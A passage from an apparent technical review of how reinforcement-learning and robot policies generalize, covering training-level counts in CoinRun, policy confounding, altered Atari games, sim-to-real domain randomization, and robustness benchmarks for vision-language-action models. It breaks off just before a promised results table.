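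These results are consistent with the Atari experiments, in which sticky actions ruined the Brute's scores. Random variation within one game only forces an agent to use feedback along the paths it takes in that game. Unlike the Brute, an agent that recognizes its surroundings can do this, whether it has learned a general skill or memorized what to do in that game. DQN's steady scores under sticky actions in five games therefore don't show how it would do in a sixth, or in a new level of one of the five.

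### How many levels are enough?

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) studied simulated machines whose positions and speeds vary continuously. A seed sets the start state and, in some tasks, the position of the goal. They trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 new ones.

In Thrower, a robot arm throws a ball toward a box. Agents trained on one seed averaged −101 on the new seeds, compared with −75 for two seeds, −53 for five and −50 for 100. Training on five seeds therefore worked nearly as well as training on 100. But when agents had to hit a specified one of five boxes, they overfitted even with 100 seeds. Overfitting also depended on the form of the observations. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, agents overfitted when they saw images but not when they received four numbers describing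 the cart and pole.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also altered the rewards at random, differently for each seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the altered rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds couldn't memorize all the alterations and mostly learned the original task, unless every reward was altered.

Thrower agents trained on more seeds still did worse when their observations were corrupted. When the researchers added strong random noise to the observations, the average score fell from −99 to −115 for the one-seed agents and from −50 to −94 for the 100-seed agents. The one-seed agents may have lost less because they relied less on their observations, but their scores also started lower and had less room to fall.

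In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) measured more precisely the effect of adding training levels. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from the left side of a level to a coin on the far right. Touching a fixed or moving obstacle ends the attempt. They used PPO to train agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply that gave the agent a new level in nearly every episode. One group of agents used a small network with DQN's design, and another used a deeper network from the IMPALA algorithm. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved.

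| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

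Agents trained on only 100 levels solved about two thirds of the new levels, so they had learned some general skill as well as details of particular levels. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to perform nearly as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on, and the smaller network needed about 16,000.

Other games required many more levels. In a maze game where the agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of them but 87.5% of new ones. The gap disappeared when agents trained on about 128,000 mazes.

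In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 in training and 2.2 on new levels. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4 but the test score rose to 8.9. With unlimited levels, both scores were about 16. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the training score eventually improved because agents with more levels are more likely to learn skills that carry over between training levels.

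Two further experiments tested whether randomness helps when the number of training levels stays at 500. In one, a random action sometimes replaced the agent's choice. In the other, the agent earned a larger bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. Each method improved success on new levels more than any of four standard remedies for overfitting, such as covering parts of the image with colored rectangles.

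Randomness thus helped more in CoinRun than in the mazes. It may have helped by showing the agent more of the situations that can arise in each level, some of which also arise in new levels. Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit to vary between environments and to be smaller where outcomes are already highly random. Random actions don't add new levels, however, so agents trained on a small set of levels can still overfit to it.

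### Policy confounding: when habits hide what matters

An agent can also fail in a level it has trained on if something pushes it off its usual path. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) explain one cause, policy confounding. Once an agent settles on a policy, it visits only some of the possible situations. Two otherwise unrelated things may always occur together in those situations, and the agent may learn to rely on one in place of the other.

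The main example is a maze with two rows and two goals at the right-hand end, one green and one purple. The agent always sees its location, but it sees a green or purple signal showing the correct goal only at the start, so it has a memory of past observations. It earns 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for each step.

Suppose the agent learns to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. If it is on the upper path, then the signal must have been green. The agent can therefore forget the signal after its first move and choose the goal from its location alone. This works unless something moves it to the other path.

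Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent uses, which here is its location. Suau and colleagues compare two predictions of the reward for an action a:

- R^π(Φ(s), a) is the reward when the agent reaches that location by following its policy π.
- R^π(do(Φ(s)), a) is the reward when something places the agent at that location, whatever happened before.

If the two predictions differ, the policy confounds the agent's view of the state. The same applies to predictions of the next state. At the green goal, the first prediction is always +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. The second can be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

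To test this, Suau and colleagues trained agents in the normal maze and evaluated them in a version with ice in the middle. The ice makes the agent slip from one row to the other, but the agent could have made the same moves in the normal maze. Agents trained with PPO improved in both versions at first. As they settled on their preferred paths, their scores fell in the icy maze but stayed high in the normal one.

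The researchers also swapped the color of the remembered signal and measured how much the agent's choices changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected the agent's choice at the top right, near the goals. After 100,000 steps, it had no effect there and mattered only at the start.

DQN agents did well in both versions. PPO learns only from the current policy's experience, but DQN stores older experience and keeps learning from it, including episodes from before the agent settled on a path. DQN developed the same problem when Suau and colleagues reduced its stored experience from 100,000 steps to 10,000.

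Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also solved the problem in this maze. It wasn't enough in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must collect a key at one end and open a door at the other. In the test, the agent starts near the door without the key, a situation that occasional random actions may rarely produce in training.

An open-loop policy can arise in the same way. In another example from Suau and colleagues, the agent sees both its location and the time step. If it always starts in the same place and follows the same path, it can infer its location from the time step, so it can ignore the observed location and choose actions from the time step alone. They cite earlier evidence that trained agents used a game's timer and background clouds as cues to their progress.

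### How the learning rule can break or preserve a habit

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) studied how PPO decides which actions to reinforce. An action's *Q-value* is the return the agent expects after taking it. Its *advantage* is the Q-value minus V, the average return the agent expects from its current situation. Researchers commonly use advantages because they make learning less noisy. Suau showed that advantages can also counteract policy confounding.

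In this version of Key2Door, the agent sees its location and whether it has the key. It starts close to the key, which it must fetch before walking to the door. Suppose the agent considers only its location when it estimates V. In cell 6, beside the door, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The advantages depend on how often the agent has the key when it gets there:

| Chance of the best action at each step | Chance of having the key in cell 6 | V in cell 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
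|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.695 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.960 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.994 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If the agent learns from Q-values, each success with the key strongly reinforces moving right in cell 6, and the rare failure without the key has no effect because its Q-value is 0. The agent can therefore easily learn to move right there whether or not it has the key. If it learns from advantages, each common success has very little effect and each rare failure has a large one, so the agent has a reason to keep checking for the key.

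Suau proved more generally that an advantage equals (1 − P) times the difference between the action's Q-value and the average Q-value of the alternatives. P is the probability of that state and action, given only what the agent uses to estimate V. The more often a state-action pair occurs, the less each occurrence affects learning.

In three small grid worlds, PPO agents that learned from advantages did well on and off their usual paths, while those that learned from Q-values did badly when they left those paths. But the PPO agents in "Bad Habits" also used advantages by default, and they failed. Suau attributes this to a common setting that rescales the advantages in each batch of experience to a standard size, which makes them large again if nearly all of them are tiny. Agents did poorly in the Key2Door test when trained with this setting and well when trained without it.

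Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, because these three were designed to expose the problem. But the result shows that a small technical choice can affect whether an agent keeps using important information, even when it doesn't change the training score.

### Atari agents and small changes to their games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested Atari agents on slightly altered games. They changed values in the console's memory while a game ran, for example to recolor an object or stop an enemy from moving. The agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions and had never seen the altered versions. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over the middle half of the test games.

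| Change to the game | DQN, before → after | PPO, before → after | IMPALA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: cars do not move | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields are three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
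| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In normal Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. Earlier work found that agents use this clue, which stops working when the opponent stands still. This misleading correlation comes from the game's programming, whereas in policy confounding the agent's behavior creates it.

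These agents failed because of how they used the screen. Blüml and colleagues say that stopping the cars makes Freeway trivial, so an open-loop agent that always pushes up would presumably have done well. The DQN and PPO agents had learned to respond to moving traffic and scored far below their usual level when the cars stopped, even though they had been trained with sticky actions.

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a young kangaroo but can also earn points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. Removing the monkeys took away the agents' main source of points, so their low scores show that they hadn't learned to complete the rescue, which is a different problem from relying on a misleading visual cue.

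About 130 people also took part. Each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal and altered versions for 15 minutes each. Average human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell clearly only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. However, the researchers chose alterations that hurt most agents and that they expected people to handle well. The comparison therefore shows that such failures exist in many games, but not how often a typical change would cause one.

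Agents given a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image coped with new colors, but most still lost much of their score when the behavior of the objects changed. The best of them, which used decision trees, kept their losses below 30% in nine of the 15 games.

In 2026, Delfosse and colleagues found a similar pattern with PPO agents in 15 of their rewritten Atari games. Most changes lowered scores, including some that made a game easier or only replaced the images of objects. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, game rules and rewards separately, because some changes also alter the goal or the best way to play.

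## Moving policies from simulation to real robots

Moving a policy from a simulator to a physical robot, which roboticists call *sim-to-real transfer*, tests whether the policy relies on details that exist only in the simulator. Blüml and colleagues chose how to alter each Atari game, but here many things change at once without anyone choosing them. The joints may have more friction, the motors may respond later, and the cameras see different light.

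Engineers train in simulation because practice on a real robot is slow and expensive and can damage it. The difference between the simulator and the robot is called the *reality gap*. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces it to physical effects that the simulator leaves out, wrong estimates of quantities such as mass, and approximations in the calculations. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy's commands may be too weak to move the real robot. Training can make the problem worse, because it reinforces anything that works in the simulator, including tricks that depend on the simulator's errors.

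### Training on many simulators at once

*Domain randomization* varies the simulator's settings during training. Let ξ stand for the settings, such as masses and friction, and let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ in a simulator with those settings. Ordinary training maximizes J(θ, ξ) for one choice of ξ. Domain randomization draws ξ from a distribution p and maximizes the average:

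J(θ) = E_{ξ∼p}[J(θ, ξ)]

The real robot does not appear in this formula. Engineers choose p hoping that the robot will behave like another simulator drawn from p. As in the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues, the agent must act without knowing which environment it is in, but here the engineers create that uncertainty on purpose.

The word "randomization" covers several changes that can affect a policy differently:

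| What varies | Examples | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Colors, textures, lighting, camera position | To disregard these features |
| Dynamics | Mass, friction, motor strength | To infer the values from how things move, or to act in a way that suits them all |
| Delay | Time between a command and its effect | To avoid relying on exact timing |
| Sensor noise | Random errors in readings | To rely less on any single reading |

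Researchers often vary several parts of the simulation at once. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which adds extra limbs to a humanoid robot, randomizes the robot's dynamics and its contact with objects. It also adds errors of about two degrees to the joint readings and delays actions by 0 to 20 milliseconds.

### Pushing a puck with and without randomization

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of randomized dynamics. A robot arm with seven joints had to push a puck to a target on a table. The puck's starting position and the target's position varied at random. The policy received the target, the joints' positions and speeds, the gripper's position, and the puck's position, orientation and speed. It lost one point at every step until the puck was close enough to the target (within 7 cm on the real table).

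Peng and colleagues randomized 95 settings. They varied the mass of each part of the arm from 0.25 to 4 times its default value, and the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times its default value. They also varied the puck's mass, friction and damping, the height of the table, and how strongly the motors corrected errors. These settings stayed the same throughout an episode, while the duration of each action and the errors in the readings changed at every step.

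All the policies trained in simulation and then ran on the real arm without further training. Some used an LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory that it updates at each step. The simulated tests below all used randomized dynamics, even for the policy that had trained without randomization.

| Policy | Trained with randomization | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
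|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM memory | Yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as extra input | Yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | Yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory | No | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The last two policies had the same kind of network and received the same observations, so randomization accounts for the difference between them. The policy trained without randomization must have used its observations of the puck and the target, since a fixed list of actions could hardly have reached random targets half the time in simulation. But its responses did not suit the real arm. When Peng and colleagues sent the same target movements to the real and simulated arms, the joints moved quite differently.

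The evidence that memory helps is weaker. The LSTM's lead over the memoryless policy on the robot, 89% to 67%, is based on few trials and could be partly luck. Peng and colleagues also did not report results for a policy with memory trained without randomization.

They then trained LSTM policies, each with one kind of randomization removed. Success on the robot fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts, 48% with fixed puck friction and 29% with a fixed duration for each action. The random extra duration had averaged only 1 to 8 milliseconds per action, depending on the episode, but it made exact timing unreliable, as random frame skips do in Atari.

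The full LSTM policy also worked under a change that was not in the simulator. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced the friction and changed how it slid, and the policy still succeeded 91% of the time.

### Why unknown dynamics make feedback valuable

Suppose a robot has to move a puck 30 cm, and a push of strength s moves it k × s centimeters, where k depends on the friction. If k is always 1 in the simulator, one push of strength 30 solves the task and the robot doesn't need to look at the result. With the same push on a real table, the puck stops 15 cm short if k is 0.5 and goes 30 cm too far if k is 2.

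Now suppose training includes all three values, but the policy isn't told which one applies. It can observe the puck's remaining distance and push again. Without memory, it has to use the same rule for every table. Pushing with a strength equal to the remaining distance fails when k is 2, because the puck overshoots by 30 cm each time, first one way and then the other. Pushing with half that strength is safer but can be slow.

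A policy with memory can make the same gentle first push, calculate k from the push's strength and the distance the puck moved, and then make an exact second push.

| Value of k | Pushes to get within 7 cm, without memory | Pushes with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The robot can use the puck's movement to work out where the puck is now and to infer a property of the table that it cannot observe directly.

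### Randomizing what the camera sees

Randomizing appearance has a different purpose. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to find an object on a table from a single camera image. The networks learned from correct answers (supervised learning) and did not choose actions.

The networks were trained on simple, unrealistic simulated images. The lighting, the camera's position, and the colors and patterns of every surface varied randomly from image to image, and up to ten other objects sat on the table as distractions. In real images, the networks located objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Using two of the networks and ordinary motion-planning software, a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

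Variety in the training images mattered. Accuracy fell considerably when Tobin and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Leaving the distracting objects out of training raised the average error in real scenes with such objects from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI combined randomized dynamics and appearance in a harder task. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over a turn, or completed 50 turns. They trained five policies with different randomizations and ran each one ten times on the real hand, using a motion-capture system to track the block:

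| Randomization in training | Median turns on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Everything | 13 |
| Everything except sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Everything except physical properties | 2 |
| Everything except effects missing from the simulator | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 |

The effects missing from the simulator included delays, slack in the motors, small random forces on the block and moments when the tracking system lost a marker. Results varied widely, and even the best policy's ten trials ranged from 1 turn to 50, so the gap between 13 and 8.5 is uncertain, though the one between 13 and 0 is much clearer.

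Memory was more useful here than in the puck experiment. The policy with memory had a median of 13 turns, compared with 3.5 and 3 for two versions without it. In a simulator without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and performed equally well, so memory helped only when the dynamics varied. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the contents of its memory correctly predicted in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

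Training took much longer with randomization. The policy needed about three years of simulated practice (1.5 hours of real time) to learn to turn the block without randomization, and about 100 years (50 hours of real time) to reach the same performance with all the randomizations.

Engineers had to choose the ranges by hand, and a good choice could become outdated. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2018 policy's median fell from 13 turns to 2 after OpenAI had modified the hand and the simulator.

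The new method, *automatic domain randomization*, starts with a single simulator matched to the robot. During training, it repeatedly moves one simulator setting to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. If the policy does well, the range grows, and if it does badly, the range shrinks. With equal training time, policies trained this way reached a median of 11.5 turns on the real hand, compared with 1 for policies trained with hand-chosen ranges. A version trained for much longer reached 42.

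Akkaya and colleagues then had the hand solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software calculated a fixed list of moves, which always solves the puzzle if the hand carries it out correctly. The neural network that moved the fingers had to be a closed-loop policy, because the cube could slip or jam. If the hand turned the wrong face, the best policies usually turned it back and continued.

In ten trials with a difficult scramble of 26 quarter turns, the best policy completed the whole sequence twice and at least half of it six times. These trials used a special cube that measured the angles of its faces. When the policy relied on cameras alone, it never completed the sequence.

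Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the policy learned about its particular cube and hand during a trial. In simulation, each flip of the cube eventually took about four seconds, 1.6 seconds less than the first. When they erased the policy's memory partway through, flips slowed down and then sped up again. Changing the simulator's dynamics had a similar effect and also caused more failures. When they disabled a joint, the policy failed much more often at first and then less often as it adjusted, though it did not fully recover.

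These tests are good evidence that the policy used feedback to learn the dynamics. If they had shown only that the policy moved differently when the cube moved, it might have just been reacting to the cube's current position, without learning anything about the cube.

### A four-legged robot that transferred without randomization

Randomized dynamics are not always necessary. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained walking policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with fixed dynamics. The policies worked on the real robot without adjustment, although an earlier study had found that policies for the same robot and similar gaits failed when transferred directly.

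The policy received the time within the walking cycle and estimates of the robot's position and movement. It adjusted a simple planned rhythm for the legs, combining a fixed sequence with feedback. During training, the learning algorithm added random variation to the actions, which exposed the policy to situations slightly off its usual path.

Xie and colleagues tested how much change the policies could withstand without the robot losing its balance within ten seconds. In simulation, a robot using a pacing gait could carry an extra 20 kg and tolerate a delay of 17 milliseconds, while the real robot could carry an extra 8 kg and tolerate 16 milliseconds. The real robot's own delay was usually under 4 milliseconds, so the policy had a wide margin for delay without being trained to have one. To avoid damaging the robot, they tested only one policy for each of two gaits this way.

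They then looked for design choices that could explain the earlier failure. One was the use of velocity. When they removed the estimate of the body's velocity from the policy's observations, the real robot could not control its sideways movement and often fell over. Randomizing the dynamics did not solve this:

| Pacing policy | Largest sideways push in simulation | Longest delay in simulation | Result on the robot |
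|---|---|---|---|
| With velocity, no randomization | 43 newtons | 17 ms | Worked |
| Without velocity, no randomization | 22 newtons | 12 ms | Failed |
| Without velocity, with randomization | 13 newtons | 38 ms | Failed |

The other choice was how stiffly the motors held the joints in their target positions. Stiff joints made the robot sensitive to the exact moment a foot touched the ground. If a foot landed later than expected, the robot sometimes kicked it backward in the air. Policies with stiff joints failed on the robot with or without randomization, while those with softer joints succeeded.

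Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization was neither necessary nor sufficient in their setting. They recommend it for differences large enough to cause trouble. For example, a policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated delays of 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. They also caution that other robots, or faster movements such as jumping, may need more randomization or better motor models.

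Their results are compatible with those of Peng and colleagues, who had done little to match their simulator to the arm. Laikago's simulator was apparently close enough for feedback to correct the remaining errors, as long as the policy received the right observations and the joints were soft.

### The cost of randomizing too widely

A policy that has to work in every simulator may not be best for the real robot. Xie and colleagues found that randomizing the dynamics reduced the Laikago robot's top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 meters per second. The memoryless puck policy in the example above has the same problem, since it must push gently on every table in case the puck slides too far.

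Engineers can instead measure the robot and adjust the simulator to match, a process called *system identification*. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator, with a mass and length unknown to the learner, stood in for the real pendulum. Scores were negative, and higher was better.

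A policy trained on the wrong initial guess scored −771. One trained on values randomized over a wide range that included the true ones scored −749, not a clear improvement. After ten short measurement runs, a policy trained on the estimated values scored −344. Once Rizvi and Tomar had any measurements, adding the widest randomization around their estimate lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

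This comparison favors measurement, as they acknowledge. Only the mass and length were unknown, and with the right values the training simulator could reproduce the target exactly. No choice of mass and length can correct a simulator that leaves out friction or slack in the gears. They also trained every policy for the same number of steps, though training across a wide range may require more. Their learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, normally uses only the current observation, so the policy probably couldn't identify the pendulum as OpenAI's hand policies identified their blocks.

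### Current practice

Recent work usually combines measurement with randomization. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) first matches the simulated motors of a robot hand to the real ones, then randomizes the friction, size and weight of the objects and adds noise to the observations. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) described calibration as the usual first step.

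Similar methods train humanoid robots for more complex tasks. In *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026), humanoids learn to carry objects together in simulations that randomize sensor noise, floor friction, joint stiffness and motor delay. Training took about 200 hours on one graphics processor.

Motors remain a major source of error. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, make the robot match the simulator by adding a fast controller to each joint. The controller measures the joint's movement and corrects it until the joint behaves like the simulator's idealized motor. With the factory controller, a robot arm deviated from the simulated path by 37 mm on average. The new controller reduced this to 2.6 mm, and a simple hand-tuned one reduced it to 4.7 mm, so most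 of the improvement came from replacing the factory controller.

With the new controller, a humanoid walked using a policy trained only in simulation. Yamamori and colleagues still randomized some physical properties during training, so their method reduced the need for randomization but did not remove it.

Researchers now also commonly use simulators without reinforcement learning. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) describes hands that learn by reinforcement, from human demonstrations, from large pretrained models, or from a combination of these. *Zero-HLM* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained humanoid model on simulated examples. The model completed 43.3% of real tasks, close to the 46.7% it achieved after training on the same number of real demonstrations.

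### Randomizing dynamics and randomizing sensors

The policies that Peng and colleagues and Andrychowicz and colleagues trained without randomization failed on real robots even though they received detailed observations. These failures, like the stiff-legged Laikago's, came mainly from reliance on the simulator's exact dynamics, not from blindness. Raffin and colleagues' fixed-rhythm quadruped controller even kept more of its speed on the real robot than a policy that used sensors. Nobody has counted the causes of all transfer failures, but reliance on inaccurate dynamics is the more common explanation in these experiments. The Laikago policies that did not observe velocity are an exception, because they needed that observation.

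Randomizing the dynamics generally encourages a policy to rely more on feedback, because the effects of its actions reveal which dynamics it faces. Randomizing an observation can discourage the policy from using that observation. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains that when an image feature such as texture varies at random and has no bearing on the correct answer, training encourages the network to make predictions that don't depend on it. The networks of Tobin and colleagues learned to find objects by shape and size, and could not learn the objects' colors.

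With sensor noise, the effect depends on the amount. Suppose a quantity varies with standard deviation σ, and its sensor adds independent noise with standard deviation n. The best linear estimate of how far the quantity is from its average multiplies the sensor's deviation from that average by

w = σ² / (σ² + n²)

If n is three times σ, w is 0.1, and the policy should mostly ignore the reading. Peng and colleagues set n to about 5% of σ, so w is 0.9975. Noise this small gives a policy almost no reason to ignore a sensor, but it can discourage responses that depend on tiny differences between readings.

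Mild noise was important for transfer. When Peng and colleagues removed it from training, success on the robot fell from 89% to 25%. When Andrychowicz and colleagues removed it for a robot hand that tracked a block with cameras, the median number of turns fell from 11.5 to 3.5. These policies had to use imperfect readings, whereas the walking policy that Raffin and colleagues trained with noise could do well without the noisy sensor.

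Engineers can also leave out a sensor. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not give their policy the hand's touch readings, because these varied with temperature and air pressure in ways that were hard to simulate. The hand could still turn the block, but Laikago could not stay upright without an estimate of its velocity.

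## Robot models that repeat a demonstrated motion when the scene changes

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". Engineers typically start with a model pretrained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate large collections of robot demonstrations, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) explains.

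Most VLAs therefore learn by imitation rather than reinforcement, so their failures don't show how rewards affect a policy. They are relevant because they are large pretrained networks with a similar problem. Imitation training penalizes a model for departing from the demonstrator's movements. If the soup is in the same place in every demonstration, the model can copy the movements without learning to find the soup.

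### High scores on tasks that barely change

The standard benchmark for VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Most studies use 40 tasks in four groups, and many models succeed more than 90% of the time. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see.

Their benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, makes larger changes, usually one at a time. The table shows average success rates from its public leaderboard for OpenVLA, an open-source model, and for pi0 and pi0.5, both from the company Physical Intelligence. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) lists the scores for each group of tasks.

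| Change | OpenVLA | pi0 | pi0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Objects swap places | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Different task | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The models do well when the demonstrated motion still works and badly when it doesn't. However, the last row may exaggerate the problem. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software reads the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. Some models may therefore have received the old instruction while being scored on the new task. In an independent test, pi0.5 succeeded 26% of the time with the new instruction and 4% with the old one. The file-name error doesn't affect the results for moved objects.

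### Ignoring the instruction or the image

Zhou and colleagues also examined individual episodes in which the model had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket.

| Change | What the arm did | What the model failed to use |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters replaced the instruction | Made nearly the same motion | The instruction |
| No salad dressing on the table | Tried to grasp it where it usually stood | The bottle's absence from the image |
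| Salad dressing in a new place | Reached toward the usual place | The bottle's position in the image |
| Alphabet soup in place of the dressing | Grasped the soup | The mismatch between the instruction and the image |

They then moved the object by increasing distances. OpenVLA and pi0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, and pi0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the benchmark's files that these distances are 14 and 28 cm. In their own test, pi0.5 succeeded about 60% of the time at 14 cm and about 9% at 28 cm. An exact copy of the demonstrated motion would probably miss an object 14 cm away, so pi0.5 seems to respond somewhat to the object's position.

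OpenVLA receives only the current image and the instruction, so, like the evolved Atari networks without memory, it cannot replay a list of actions by counting time steps. It has to infer its progress through the motion from the image, perhaps from the position of the arm. A model can therefore ignore the object it is supposed to grasp and still depend on the rest of the image.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that VLAs rely on camera images by replacing every image with a black one, which cut success to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the main camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time.

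*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to LIBERO-PRO from an overlapping team, cautions that the failures on altered tasks alone do not establish memorization. It also tests feedback more directly. In some episodes, the target object moves while the robot is working. The model then receives either live images or the last image from before the move, repeated until the episode ends.

When an object moved, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with a frozen image. The published figures imply that live images raised its success rate by 51.5 percentage points in episodes where no object moved. The model used visual feedback to complete its usual motion, but that feedback rarely helped it follow an object to a new place. Part of the 51.5-point gain may come from seeing the arm move, which a frozen image cannot show.

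*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested switching the robot to replayed actions from an undisturbed episode once something had changed. This reduced average success for all five models tested, for example from 73.8% to 49.7% for pi0.5. The models' own responses were therefore more useful than a replay, though many were inadequate.

### Why scores hold up better on LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, changes seven aspects of LIBERO's tasks. Several models keep much of their score under some of these changes:

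| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Arrangement of objects | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting position | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |

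LIBERO-Plus counts two kinds of change as rearrangement, which may explain why its results for rearranged objects seem to contradict LIBERO-PRO, where pi0 scored zero when objects swapped places. One kind adds unfamiliar objects and leaves the target where it was, so the demonstrated motion can still work. The other moves or turns the target. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, the added objects reduced several models' success only slightly, but success dropped significantly when the target moved.

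Swapping objects is also a harder test than shifting them randomly, because another object is now where the model expects the target. The overall averages differ less than you would expect from the scores of zero, with pi0 averaging 54% on LIBERO-Plus and 44% on LIBERO-PRO.

The camera results suggest a different weakness. These models do use the image, but their responses suit only the familiar viewpoint. Moving the camera doesn't move the soup, so a robot that replayed the right actions would still succeed.

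Newer models still score lower on LIBERO-Plus than on LIBERO, but the gap has narrowed. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* that FastWAM scored 97.0% on LIBERO and 55.3% on a sample of LIBERO-Plus, while their best model scored 81.1% on the same sample. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above pi0.5.

### Replacing the instruction with "Do something"

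Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, tested how much models depend on the instruction by leaving LIBERO's scenes alone and changing only the text. These are the results for pi0 and pi0.5 before any modification to improve their use of language:

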